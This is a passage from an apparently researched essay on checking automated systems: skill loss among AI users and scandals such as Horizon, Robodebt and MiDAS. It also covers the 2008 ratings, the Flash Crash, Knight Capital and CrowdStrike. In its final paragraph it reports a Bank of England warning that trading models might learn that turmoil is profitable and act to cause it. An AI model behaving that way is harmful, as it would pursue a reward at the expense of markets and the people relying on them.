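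The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a smaller lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a true rate as low as about 23% after AI. The AI also gave these doctors no measurable benefit while they had it, so they may have paid it little attention, in which case removing it would have changed little. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline, although the doctors may have improved with practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

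### How much practice keeps a skill alive

Theory gives a stronger reason for concern than these data do. In the economic model, experience depends on practice and fades without it. *The Institutional Window* adds that a reliable AI teaches its checkers less, because people learn from diagnosing its failures and it has few of them. For skill to hold steady, the share of cases that a person actively works through has to be at least

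fading / (learning per failure × AI failure rate + fading)

With invented rates of 0.1 for fading and 1 for learning, the share is 50% when the AI fails on 10% of cases and 91% when it fails on 1%. The paper similarly estimates that radiologists would have to read more than nine in ten scans without decisive help from the AI to keep their unaided skill, which would remove much of the reason for buying it.

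That figure assumes that people learn nothing from checking a correct answer. The paper shows that better AI still increases the required share as long as a correct answer teaches less than a failure does, but the increase can be very small. In the example, if a correct answer teaches half as much as a failure, the share rises only from 15% to 17%. The size of the increase in practice therefore depends on how much people learn from checking correct answers, which the formula can't determine.

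How learners use the AI also seems to matter. The Social Europe article describes an experiment with Turkish secondary-school students who practised mathematics with an AI tutor. Students whose tutor gave answers did much better during practice but worse in the exam than students who had no AI tutor. A tutor that gave only hints did not lower exam results.

The collapse in mathematical competence that people feared from calculators never came. Osano attributes this to two conditions: pupils learned the basics first, and they still had to learn to formulate problems and construct proofs because calculators couldn't do either. AI removes the second condition because it can attempt every part of the work.

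### Where the next checkers will come from

Even if today's experts keep their skills, somebody has to replace them when they retire. Gan reports that Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) used American payroll records to find that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers after late 2022. The fall was concentrated where people use AI to replace work rather than assist with it. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found that junior employment at companies that advertised for staff to integrate generative AI fell by about 9% relative to other companies within six quarters, mainly because those that advertised hired more slowly. Senior employment did not show a similar fall.

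The cause is disputed. Lambert and Schindler (2026) point out that the jobs exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home. When they included both factors in their analysis of hiring, the effect of AI shrank sharply and often disappeared, while the effect of remote work remained. Gan's own study, which first appeared in July 2026, found that office jobs that mainly involve producing work had grown more slowly since 2012 than jobs that mainly involve judging it, and that this trend did not change after 2022. A test for a separate effect on young workers found none, but it used employment data, which don't measure hiring.

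A shortage of experienced checkers would also take a long time to appear. Suppose the number of trainees fell permanently by 16%, training took ten years, and 3.3% of senior staff left each year, a rate Gan uses for illustration. The number of senior checkers would not change for ten years. It would be less than 5% lower after 20 years, and would take about 31 years to fall by 8%, half of the eventual decline. Employers would have decades to train more people, but little warning that they needed to.

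Reviewers at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, are already under visible strain. Gan found that the number of reviews had kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper. But the reviews had become shorter since 2022, and reviewers reported less confidence in them. The strain comes from the rise in submissions, and it is too soon for a missing generation of experts to be the cause.

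Experiments have therefore shown that attention declines, although the size of the decline in everyday work with AI is uncertain. Lasting loss of skill among experts is mostly inferred from one disputed study and older experience with automation, and nobody can yet test the prediction that there will be a shortage of checkers. The colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors find growths without software, but did not test whether the doctors had become worse at noticing the software's mistakes, which is the skill that checking an AI requires.

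## How long unchecked errors stay hidden

An error that gets past a checker can still come to light when someone it harms complains. The four automated systems in this section accused people of theft, fraud or owing money to the state. Many of the accused knew immediately that the accusation was false, but the organisations with the power to correct it took between about 20 months and 20 years to accept that they were right.

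### Missing money that never existed

Self-employed subpostmasters run most branches of the Post Office, a company owned by the British state. In about September 1999, the Post Office began giving them Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office held the subpostmaster liable for the difference and often prosecuted.

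If a branch receives £5,000 in cash and Horizon records the delivery twice, the accounts show £10,000 and the branch appears to have lost £5,000. The Dalmellington bug, a fault of this type, affected branches between 2010 and 2015. It is one of 29 bugs, errors and defects in the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019). Twelve of the 29 appear in only one calendar year, while ten span five years or more. At least five had no effect on branch accounts. Fujitsu knew about some of the long-lasting faults. Its staff opened a log entry in 2000 about problems after the replacement of branch equipment, and were still updating it in 2007.

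The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show false losses. Subpostmasters began complaining almost as soon as they had the system. The inquiry also concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that Horizon could be wrong. But the Post Office insisted for years that Horizon's data was always accurate.

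Williams estimates that British courts convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. The Post Office suspended thousands more or made them repay losses that had never happened. Some of these people went to prison or became bankrupt, and families attribute 13 suicides to the affair. Williams could not establish what caused those deaths, but thinks there is a real possibility that they were connected to it.

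In December 2019, the High Court ruled in a case brought by 555 claimants that Horizon had been unreliable. Parliament quashed most of the convictions in 2024. By 30 September 2026, redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to over 14,000 people, or roughly £120,000 each, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Taxpayers have paid most of this. Fujitsu accepted a moral obligation to contribute but had paid nothing when a parliamentary committee reported in early 2026, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026).

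Nobody has yet fully established who was responsible. Williams has published only the first volume of his report, which covers the victims and their compensation. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry is giving the people he criticises in the remaining volumes a chance to respond. Police are focusing on 15 suspects (Rowe, *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*). They say the files prosecutors need to decide on charges may not be ready until late 2027 or early 2028.

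### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Horizon's errors came from software faults, whereas Australia's Robodebt scheme worked as its designers intended but used the wrong method. It began in 2015 and looked for overpaid benefits going back to the financial year 2010–11, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave the total for a longer period, often a year. If that total didn't match what a person had told the benefits agency, the system sent them a request for an explanation. When people didn't reply or couldn't supply old payslips, it spread the total evenly across the fortnights.

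Take someone who works for half a year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$100. These rates are invented, but the calculation follows the scheme's method:

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while working | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
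| Earnings per fortnight while on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due for 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |

The person correctly received A$6,500 but would have to repay A$5,850 of it under the scheme. Averaging is accurate for someone with a steady wage, but many people on benefits have irregular work, so the method was least accurate for the people it was used on.

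Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The practice also broke social security law, and the commission found that this was known from the beginning, as Schneider explains in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Government lawyers had warned about it in late 2014, before the scheme started.

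The Australian government conceded in court in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims above 500,000. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every debt that relied on averaging to zero, according to *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

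### Fraud findings in Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers' and sent the claimant a questionnaire when the two differed. The questionnaire often went to an online account that the claimant had stopped using after finding work. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the software could issue a fraud finding without an employee looking at the case. The agency then demanded the benefits back plus a penalty of four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

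MiDAS also made a version of the Australian mistake by spreading the pay an employer reported for a quarter evenly over the quarter's weeks. Someone who was unemployed for two months and then started a job would appear to have concealed earnings from those two months.

Claimants sued in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings later that year. In December 2016 it emerged that the agency had reviewed 22,427 of these findings and that 93% were wrong. About 40,000 people had faced false accusations, counting cases in which an employee had some part in the decision. By 2017 the agency had refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million in damages.

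Checking a few MiDAS cases would have exposed the problem at the start. Because 93% of findings were wrong, a random sample of three would have had a 99.97% chance of including at least one mistake, provided that the reviewer could recognise it. The agency didn't check, even though it would have taken little time or money, so MiDAS is a poor example of errors staying hidden because checking takes too much of either.

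In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, people made most of the final decisions. Parents received money in advance towards the cost of childcare and had to show they had paid their own share. The tax authority treated even a small gap in the paperwork as a reason to take back everything. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not document €200 of fees might have to repay all of it. The authority also labelled many parents as fraudsters, often without good evidence, and refused to let them pay in instalments.

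From 2013, a risk model helped choose which applications officials examined. It gave some applicants higher scores because they did not have Dutch nationality, and officials did not see the reasons for a score. But many victims came to the authority's attention because it suspected their childcare agency, not because of the model. The main error that ruined families was the all-or-nothing reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019.

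The responsible junior minister apologised in June 2019. A parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Early estimates put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, but the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000. Compensation starts at €30,000 per parent, and the total cost runs to billions of euros.

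### From the warning to the admission

| System | Start | Early warning | Official admission or ruling | Delay after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | September 1999 | Before launch, known to Fujitsu staff | December 2019 | 20 years |
| Robodebt | July 2015 | Late 2014, government lawyers | November 2019 | 5 years |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | April 2015, claimants' lawsuit | December 2016 | 20 months |
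| Dutch childcare benefits | 2013 (risk model and stricter fraud policy) | 2014, a lawyer for parents | June 2019 | 5 years |

The dates are not strictly comparable. Public inquiries in Britain and Australia searched the files for early warnings, and a similar search in Michigan might have found one before 2015. Some of the Dutch authority's unfair recoveries also date from well before 2013.

The number of cases may have affected how long the errors stayed hidden. Horizon evidence led to about five convictions a month, spread across courts throughout the United Kingdom. Robodebt affected nearly 8,000 people a month, and legal advice centres began to see the same letter repeatedly. Automation that takes little effort to run can therefore make an error easier to notice, because it repeats the error so often. That helps only if somebody sees the cases together and officials listen.

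### Why complaints did not reveal a pattern

All four organisations presumed that the computer's or the official's figure was right and required the accused to disprove it. Subpostmasters needed Fujitsu's records to do this but couldn't see them. Australians had to find payslips that could be more than five years old. In Michigan, people's failure to answer was held against them even when they had never read the question.

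Even prosecutions tested the evidence less thoroughly than one might expect. Williams finds it very likely that the Post Office charged many people with both theft and false accounting. Their lawyers would have explained that pleading guilty to false accounting would probably keep them out of prison. An innocent person could reasonably choose to do so, but everyone else saw the plea as confirmation that Horizon had been right. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry knows of only 50 to 60 people who were prosecuted but not convicted.

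Each court also saw only one case at a time, which made the computer look more trustworthy than it was. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts once a week, and the software creates a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 accounts, or 52 a year. If eight subpostmasters a year really steal, the software causes 52 of the 60 shortfalls, or 87%. An expert could truthfully tell each court that the system gets 99.99% of accounts right, even though most of the defendants would be innocent.

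The invented figure of eight thefts a year is close to the conviction rate before Horizon. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, reports only 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999, compared with more than 900 between 1999 and 2015. The yearly rate rose about sevenfold. That increase should have prompted an investigation, but it wasn't enough to prove that Horizon was making errors, since a better accounting system might also catch more thieves. The Post Office could have tested which explanation was right by tracing the missing money in a random sample of cases. Finding that nobody had spent, banked or hidden it would have been good evidence that it never existed.

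Handling complaints one at a time can also prevent a ruling from helping anyone but the person who complained. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Australian tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. An appeal could have led to a published ruling, but the government did not appeal. It also left the scheme unchanged, so other people kept receiving demands based on the same calculation.

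Officials also had reasons to discount complaints. Some people do steal from their employers or lie about their income, and guilty people often blame the computer too. The officials' organizations also had a financial incentive. Freeths' *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026) argues that the Post Office gained millions of pounds from subpostmasters who repaid supposed shortfalls, and did not question the profit. Freeths represented the claimants, so it has an interest in this account, but the Post Office clearly had this incentive. Robodebt was a budget measure intended to save money, and MiDAS penalties brought Michigan's agency revenue.

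These organisations, like the health insurer that keeps the money when it wrongly refuses a claim, stood to lose by finding their errors, at least until they had to pay compensation. By then, many of the people who had ignored the warnings had left their posts.

### The presumption that computers work

English law supported the Post Office's position. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the side relying on a computer document in court to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing this rule. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office had pressed for the change because prosecutions could fail when evidence didn't meet the rule's technical requirements.

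The repeal took effect in 2000, a few months after the Horizon roll-out began. Since then courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it may not have been. If the defence produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable. But the evidence the defence needs is usually inside a system that the other side controls.

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform between January and April 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). It suggested that new rules should cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of an AI system. The rules would not cover breathalyser readings or material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. The ministry worried that a broader rule would slow the courts, which handle many cases involving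 digital evidence.

In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption. A court could then have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was satisfied it was reliable. Police could still have used an undisputed phone record without calling an expert, so the proposal dealt with much of the ministry's concern about delay.

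Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, understood that the minister wanted to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle cases. Such rules could make prosecutors disclose faults and explain how a system works, but they would leave the presumption in place. Arbuthnot called that an "absurdity". The Conservative peer Lord Keen said in the same debate that the need to remove the presumption was "now clear".

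Other countries have stricter requirements for computer evidence. Arbuthnot cited a letter in which the minister said that French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that German systems must meet formal test protocols before courts rely on their output. He observed that criminal justice in these countries still functioned. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* refers to revelations in August 2025 that the English courts service had covered up a bug in its own software that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or appear lost.

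Abolishing the presumption would probably have helped some subpostmasters, but there is reason to doubt that it would have prevented the scandal, because the old rule, section 69, didn't stop earlier prosecutions. Lord Beamish told the Lords about a Northumberland postmistress prosecuted in 1998, when section 69 still applied. She received the letter overturning her conviction in February 2026, 28 years later, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026).

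The other reason is that most victims never faced a criminal court, so no rule of criminal evidence would have protected them. The Post Office recovered money from its victims under their contracts, and the people caught up in Robodebt received a demand. Baroness Kidron asked the minister how somebody can challenge a system that they have no proper access to, as reported by Parallel Parliament, and her question applies to these victims as well.

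### When two records disagree

Some automated systems make errors constantly, but none of the errors stay hidden for long. When people pay each other through different banks, each bank keeps its own record, and staff or software compare the two at least once a day. If one bank's records show that its customers sent £2,000,000 to customers of another bank, and the other bank's records show £1,999,910, the £90 difference appears the same evening. The banks then compare individual payments until they find the error, such as a payment that the sending bank recorded as £100 and the receiving bank as £10.

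Reconciliation, the process of checking that financial records agree, can catch mistakes that human checkers have missed. In April 2024 the American bank Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Financial Times later reported that two employees had missed the error, including one whose job was to check the transaction. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and found the mistake 90 minutes after it was posted. The bank reversed the entry within hours, and no money left the bank.

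Reconciliation takes little human work, since a computer can do most of it, and the number of payments hardly matters. This gives some support to the view that checking can keep up with automation. But Horizon, Robodebt and MiDAS also involved comparing two records. A subpostmaster counted the cash in the branch and compared it with Horizon's figure, so a false shortfall often appeared the next time the branch balanced its accounts. The comparison showed that one of the two figures was wrong but not which one, and the Post Office assumed it was the subpostmaster's.

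Neither bank can make that assumption. Each keeps its own records, would lose money by accepting the other's mistakes, and can afford to dispute them. A subpostmaster who disagreed with Horizon had no independent log of the transactions and could lose the branch. Reconciliation works well between banks partly because they have roughly equal power.

The two records must also measure the same thing. Robodebt compared a yearly total with fortnightly earnings, and MiDAS compared quarterly pay with weekly claims. Both treated a difference created by their own arithmetic as evidence of dishonesty. If the Australian government had asked employers for fortnightly payslips, the person in the example would have had no debt.

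Reconciliation cannot find an error that both records contain. At the railway, comparing the refunds the agent approved with the payments that left the bank would show whether the amounts matched, but not whether the passengers were entitled to them. Reconciliation therefore suits payments, stock and other things that two parties can count separately, and is much less useful for checking judgements.

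### Failures that never reach an inquiry

These four cases are weak evidence of how long automated errors usually stay hidden, because governments set up inquiries when an error has lasted for years and harmed many people. If a benefits office sends out a hundred wrong letters and apologises three days later, no inquiry follows. Studying only known scandals therefore makes long delays look more common than they are.

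Investigating only the errors that lasted longest can make the typical delay seem much longer than it is. If 990 of 1,000 errors come to light after a month and the other ten after ten years, the average delay is about two months. If inquiries cover only those ten, the average delay in their reports will be ten years.

The ten still make up more than half of the undiscovered errors at any given time, because they stay hidden for a combined 100 years, compared with 82.5 years for the other 990. An organisation could therefore find 99% of its errors within a month and have most of its undiscovered errors among the remaining 1%.

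The known cases are also incomplete because some failures may never come to light. Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used a program called Capture, which ran on separate computers and relied on floppy disks that could become corrupted. Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office had no information about Capture when he first raised it. Campaigners and former users had to piece together how it worked.

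The government has since paid more than £9 million to people affected by Capture. In October 2026 it announced an independent investigation into the other software that branches used before Horizon, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Horizon replaced those programs more than 20 years ago, and nobody yet knows whether they also created false shortfalls.

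## Whether unchecked errors do their damage one at a time or together

Hidden errors like the railway's wrong refunds threaten a whole system only if something makes them happen together, surface together or trigger each other. Four well-documented failures, all from before today's AI agents, show how that happens and what stops it.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose each of 1,000 firms uses software with a 0.1% chance a year of failing and costing the firm £1 million. The average total loss is £1 million a year, whether the firms all use different programs or the same one. But if a shared program failed at every firm at once, it would cost them £1 billion in a single year, while independent failures of different programs would rarely cost more than a few million.

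| | Separate programs | One shared program | A tenth of each firm's risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 37% | 99.9% | 41% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail in one year | Practically zero | 0.1% | 0.01% |

A joint reserve of £5 million would cover the losses in about 99.9% of years, whether the firms use separate programs or share one. When the reserve falls short, firms with separate programs will usually need another £1 million, while firms with a shared program will need another £995 million.

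Past experience is a poor guide to this danger, because a shared program is more dangerous than separate ones but will usually have failed less often. Over 20 years, separate programs would fail about 20 times in total, while a shared program would have a 98% chance of never failing. In the last column, almost all of the risk of a disaster comes from the shared part, even though that part is small.

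Firms share a risk from the start if they rely on the same component, or on the same model for judging what is safe. Losses can also become linked after an error, when trading partners react to each other. If each £1 of forced selling lowers prices enough to force another 50p of selling, an initial £1 leads to £2 of selling in total. At 90p the total is £10, and at £1 or more the selling continues until somebody outside the chain starts buying. A sudden loss of trust can do similar damage, because people who can't tell good products from bad ones may refuse both.

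### Mortgage ratings before 2008

In the years before 2008, American banks bundled thousands of home loans at a time and sold securities that paid investors out of the borrowers' repayments. Defaults hit the lowest-ranked securities first, and the highest-ranked lost money only if a great many borrowers defaulted. Investors relied on grades from rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). The best grade, triple-A, meant that a loss was very unlikely.

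The chance of a loss depended on how the defaults were linked. Suppose a pool has 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and a top-ranked security loses money if more than 20 default. If borrowers default independently, the chance of a loss is about one in 50 million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that house prices fall across the country, in which case 43% of borrowers default, and that otherwise only 3% do. The average default rate is still 5%, but the security now loses money about one time in 20, a risk that even a perfect check of every loan file would not have revealed.

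The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the 2008 financial crisis, found that financial institutions had traded mortgage securities that they had never examined or that they knew to be defective. The commission's chairman, quoted in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*, said that Moody's gave 9,029 mortgage securities a triple-A rating in 2006, more than 30 every working day.

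Moody's might have been able to afford to check the loan files. If ten of these securities shared each pool, each pool held 3,000 loans, and each file took ten minutes to read, it would have needed about 225 full-time readers to check every file, or 23 to check a random tenth. Its revenue from rating complex securities had grown by 523% since 1998. But the banks that sold the securities paid for the ratings and could go to a competitor, so a stricter agency risked losing business. The lenders that had foreclosure papers signed unread similarly saved money by not paying people to read them.

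Banks also pooled lower-ranked securities and sold ranked claims on the pools, known as collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission explains that this created new demand for securities that had been hard to sell. Pooling would have made the securities safer if they had failed at different times, but a nationwide fall in house prices threatened them all. The commission concluded that risk had been concentrated, though policymakers thought it had been diversified.

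The credit rating agencies kept giving top ratings for months after the housing market began to collapse, according to Insurance Journal (2011). According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a report by the staff of Senators Carl Levin and Tom Coburn, the agencies downgraded hundreds of securities within days in July 2007, and on one day in January 2008 S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. The staff argue that the July downgrades set off the collapse of the market for these securities. The agencies helped make the losses arrive together by correcting many old misjudgements at once.

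The economists Tri Vi Dang, Gary Gorton and Bengt Holmström have a theory of why trust in debt can vanish quickly. Suppose a security promises £80 and is backed by a house worth between £90 and £110. It will pay £80 either way, so nobody gains by paying for a valuation, and strangers can trade it safely. Then bad news makes the house equally likely to be worth £60 or £100. The security is now worth either £60 or £80, or £70 on average. A buyer who doesn't know which value is right suspects that the seller does, and offers only £60. Owners of sound securities then refuse to sell, so the market for those securities closes even though the average value has fallen by just an eighth.

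In this theory, some ignorance is useful because if traders inspected everything in good times, those with less information would worry about being cheated and trade less. That is a serious argument against checking everything, but it depends on the debt being safe in almost all circumstances, and before 2008 much of it wasn't.

The American government contained the crisis by taking control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and rescuing the insurer AIG, among other measures. By the time the commission reported, about four million families had lost their homes to foreclosure.

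Of the four cases, this one best fits the prediction by Catalini and colleagues that hidden errors pile up and then cause a sudden shock. It also weakens the view that firms protect themselves when their own money is at stake, because the investment bank Merrill Lynch lost billions on securities its managers had thought especially safe. The commission blamed the crisis on bad ratings and also on heavy borrowing, much of which firms had to renew every night. A bank with £3 of its own money behind every £100 of assets fails if those assets lose more than 3%, so the same rating errors would have done much less damage to banks with less debt.

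### The Flash Crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about 36 minutes, although the program that started the fall had followed its owner's instructions. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes its main findings and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

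At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The price of these contracts follows the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. The same trader had taken more than five hours to complete an earlier sale of the same size.

High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and began trading them with each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes a 14-second burst in which they traded about 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program was set to sell more as trading volume rose. If 10,000 contracts traded in a minute, it would try to sell 900. If the same contracts changed hands until the count reached 50,000, it would try to sell 4,500, even though there were no new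 buyers.

The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes, and offers to buy shrank to less than 1% of their level that morning. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and soon began to recover. Individual shares kept falling for longer, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes before. Exchanges later cancelled these trades but not those closer to the earlier prices, so somebody who had sold at half the normal price had to accept the loss.

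Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-speed traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse, because they bought or sold the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could. They also think such crashes probably do little lasting harm to how well markets direct money to good uses. Checking each order separately would not have helped much, because the danger came from how the programs responded to each other.

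### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the part that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody tested Power Peg again, so the error went undetected for seven years.

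In July 2012 Knight installed new software on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. When Knight began using the setting again on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg. The function did not detect that it had already filled the orders, so it kept buying and selling shares.

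Before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but staff generally didn't read messages of that type. The software then turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in about 45 minutes. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which started Power Peg on those too.

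Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in mistaken long and short positions and lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The account that held the trades had a $2 million limit. At an even pace, the mistaken trades would have passed that limit in less than a second, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent the orders.

The loss pushed Knight close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Its parent company combined with a competitor the following July. The market survived. Prices moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks in which Knight made over half of the trades, so some other investors got worse prices and others got better ones, but most of the loss fell on Knight.

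Defenders of liability would want Knight to bear the loss, but the prospect of such a loss had not made it careful enough. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after mistakenly using test data in live trading. It tightened the controls on that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send faulty orders. Knight paid the regulator a $12 million penalty for the 2012 failure, much less than it had already lost.

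### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's *Falcon* security software runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. It regularly receives small files that describe new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a feature introduced in February 2024. The feature's definition listed 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20.

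For months the missing 21st item didn't matter, because the tests and the first updates accepted any value for it and the program never tried to read it. On 19 July an update required a specific value, so the program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the update because the checker was also written for 21 items. The company released new versions of its main program in stages, but not these smaller files.

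CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). This protected computers that hadn't yet received the file, but many that had crashed needed repair by hand. About 99% of the affected software was running again by 29 July. Macs and Linux computers were unaffected.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The crashes were so disruptive because many of the devices belonged to organisations that run essential services. Gorelick (2024) cites an estimate by the insurance company Parametrix that Fortune 500 companies lost about $5.4 billion. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* adds that this estimate excludes Microsoft, and that Parametrix expected insurance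 to cover only 10% to 20% of the loss. Healthcare companies lost the most, at $1.94 billion.

### Defences that don't check every action

People couldn't have checked each of Knight's four million trades. The most useful defences in these cases limit how much damage an unchecked error can do.

| Defence | Mortgage ratings | Flash Crash | Knight Capital | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | Little use against slow losses | Steadied the E-mini | Missing | Too late for computers that had crashed |
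| Staged release | Little use, as defaults took too long | Not relevant | Used, but the stages tested nothing | Missing for this type of file |
| Limit on size or spending | Less borrowing would have helped | No limit on price or time | Existed, but couldn't stop orders | Not relevant |
| Reversal | No | Worst trades cancelled | Very limited | File withdrawn in 78 minutes, repairs took days |
| Diversity | Agencies made similar mistakes | Little use once programs reacted to each other | Other brokers kept trading | Macs and Linux kept working |

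A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading automatically when prices move too far. The five-second pause worked because it gave buyers time to return. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more short pauses of this kind, followed by an orderly reopening. But Benzinga's *SEC Report* notes that the breakers meant to halt the entire American share market were never triggered that day. Halts can also make matters worse. China introduced market-wide breakers in January 2016 and suspended them after four trading days, two of which had ended early. Investors had an incentive to sell before the next halt prevented them from doing so.

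Staged release means giving an update to a few users first. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the computers that crashed, it would have disabled 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. However, the delay gives attackers longer to exploit computers that don't yet have the new protection. Staging also only reveals a fault if the early stages use the part that might fail. Knight had installed its new software over several days, but the setting that started Power Peg wasn't in use until 1 August, so the problem couldn't show up in the earlier stages.

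Spending limits have to cover the total as well as each agent. If a firm runs 10,000 AI agents that can each spend £1,000 a day, and all of them make the same mistake for three days, the firm can lose £30 million without any agent exceeding its limit. A limit on the total would stop them sooner if it blocked payments automatically. Knight's managers saw the unwanted trades accumulating on a screen, but the screen didn't show the limit and couldn't stop the orders.

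Whether a mistake can be reversed depends on what has happened since. A bank can correct a false entry before money leaves the account, but it may never recover money that a customer has withdrawn. Holding large payments for a day therefore makes mistakes much easier to undo.

Having several suppliers makes failures smaller but more frequent. If the 1,000 firms are split equally among ten suppliers, each with a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, some supplier will fail in about 1% of years instead of 0.1%, and each failure will stop 100 firms instead of 1,000. The average loss is the same, but the 900 firms still working can help, as when one hospital takes another's patients. If every firm needs all ten suppliers, having more of them makes things worse, because any one failure stops every firm. Having several suppliers helps less when their products share mistakes, as AI models from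 different companies often do.

These defences work best against errors that show up quickly. The railway's wrong refunds cost too little each day to exceed a spending limit that leaves room for ordinary refunds, and most would surface long after any sensible trial period, so the railway still needs to check random samples and keep enough money in reserve.

### What financial regulators expect from AI agents

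Regulators worry that AI could link financial firms in several of these ways at once. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. It also warned that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk, as many did before 2008. It added that trading models might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it.

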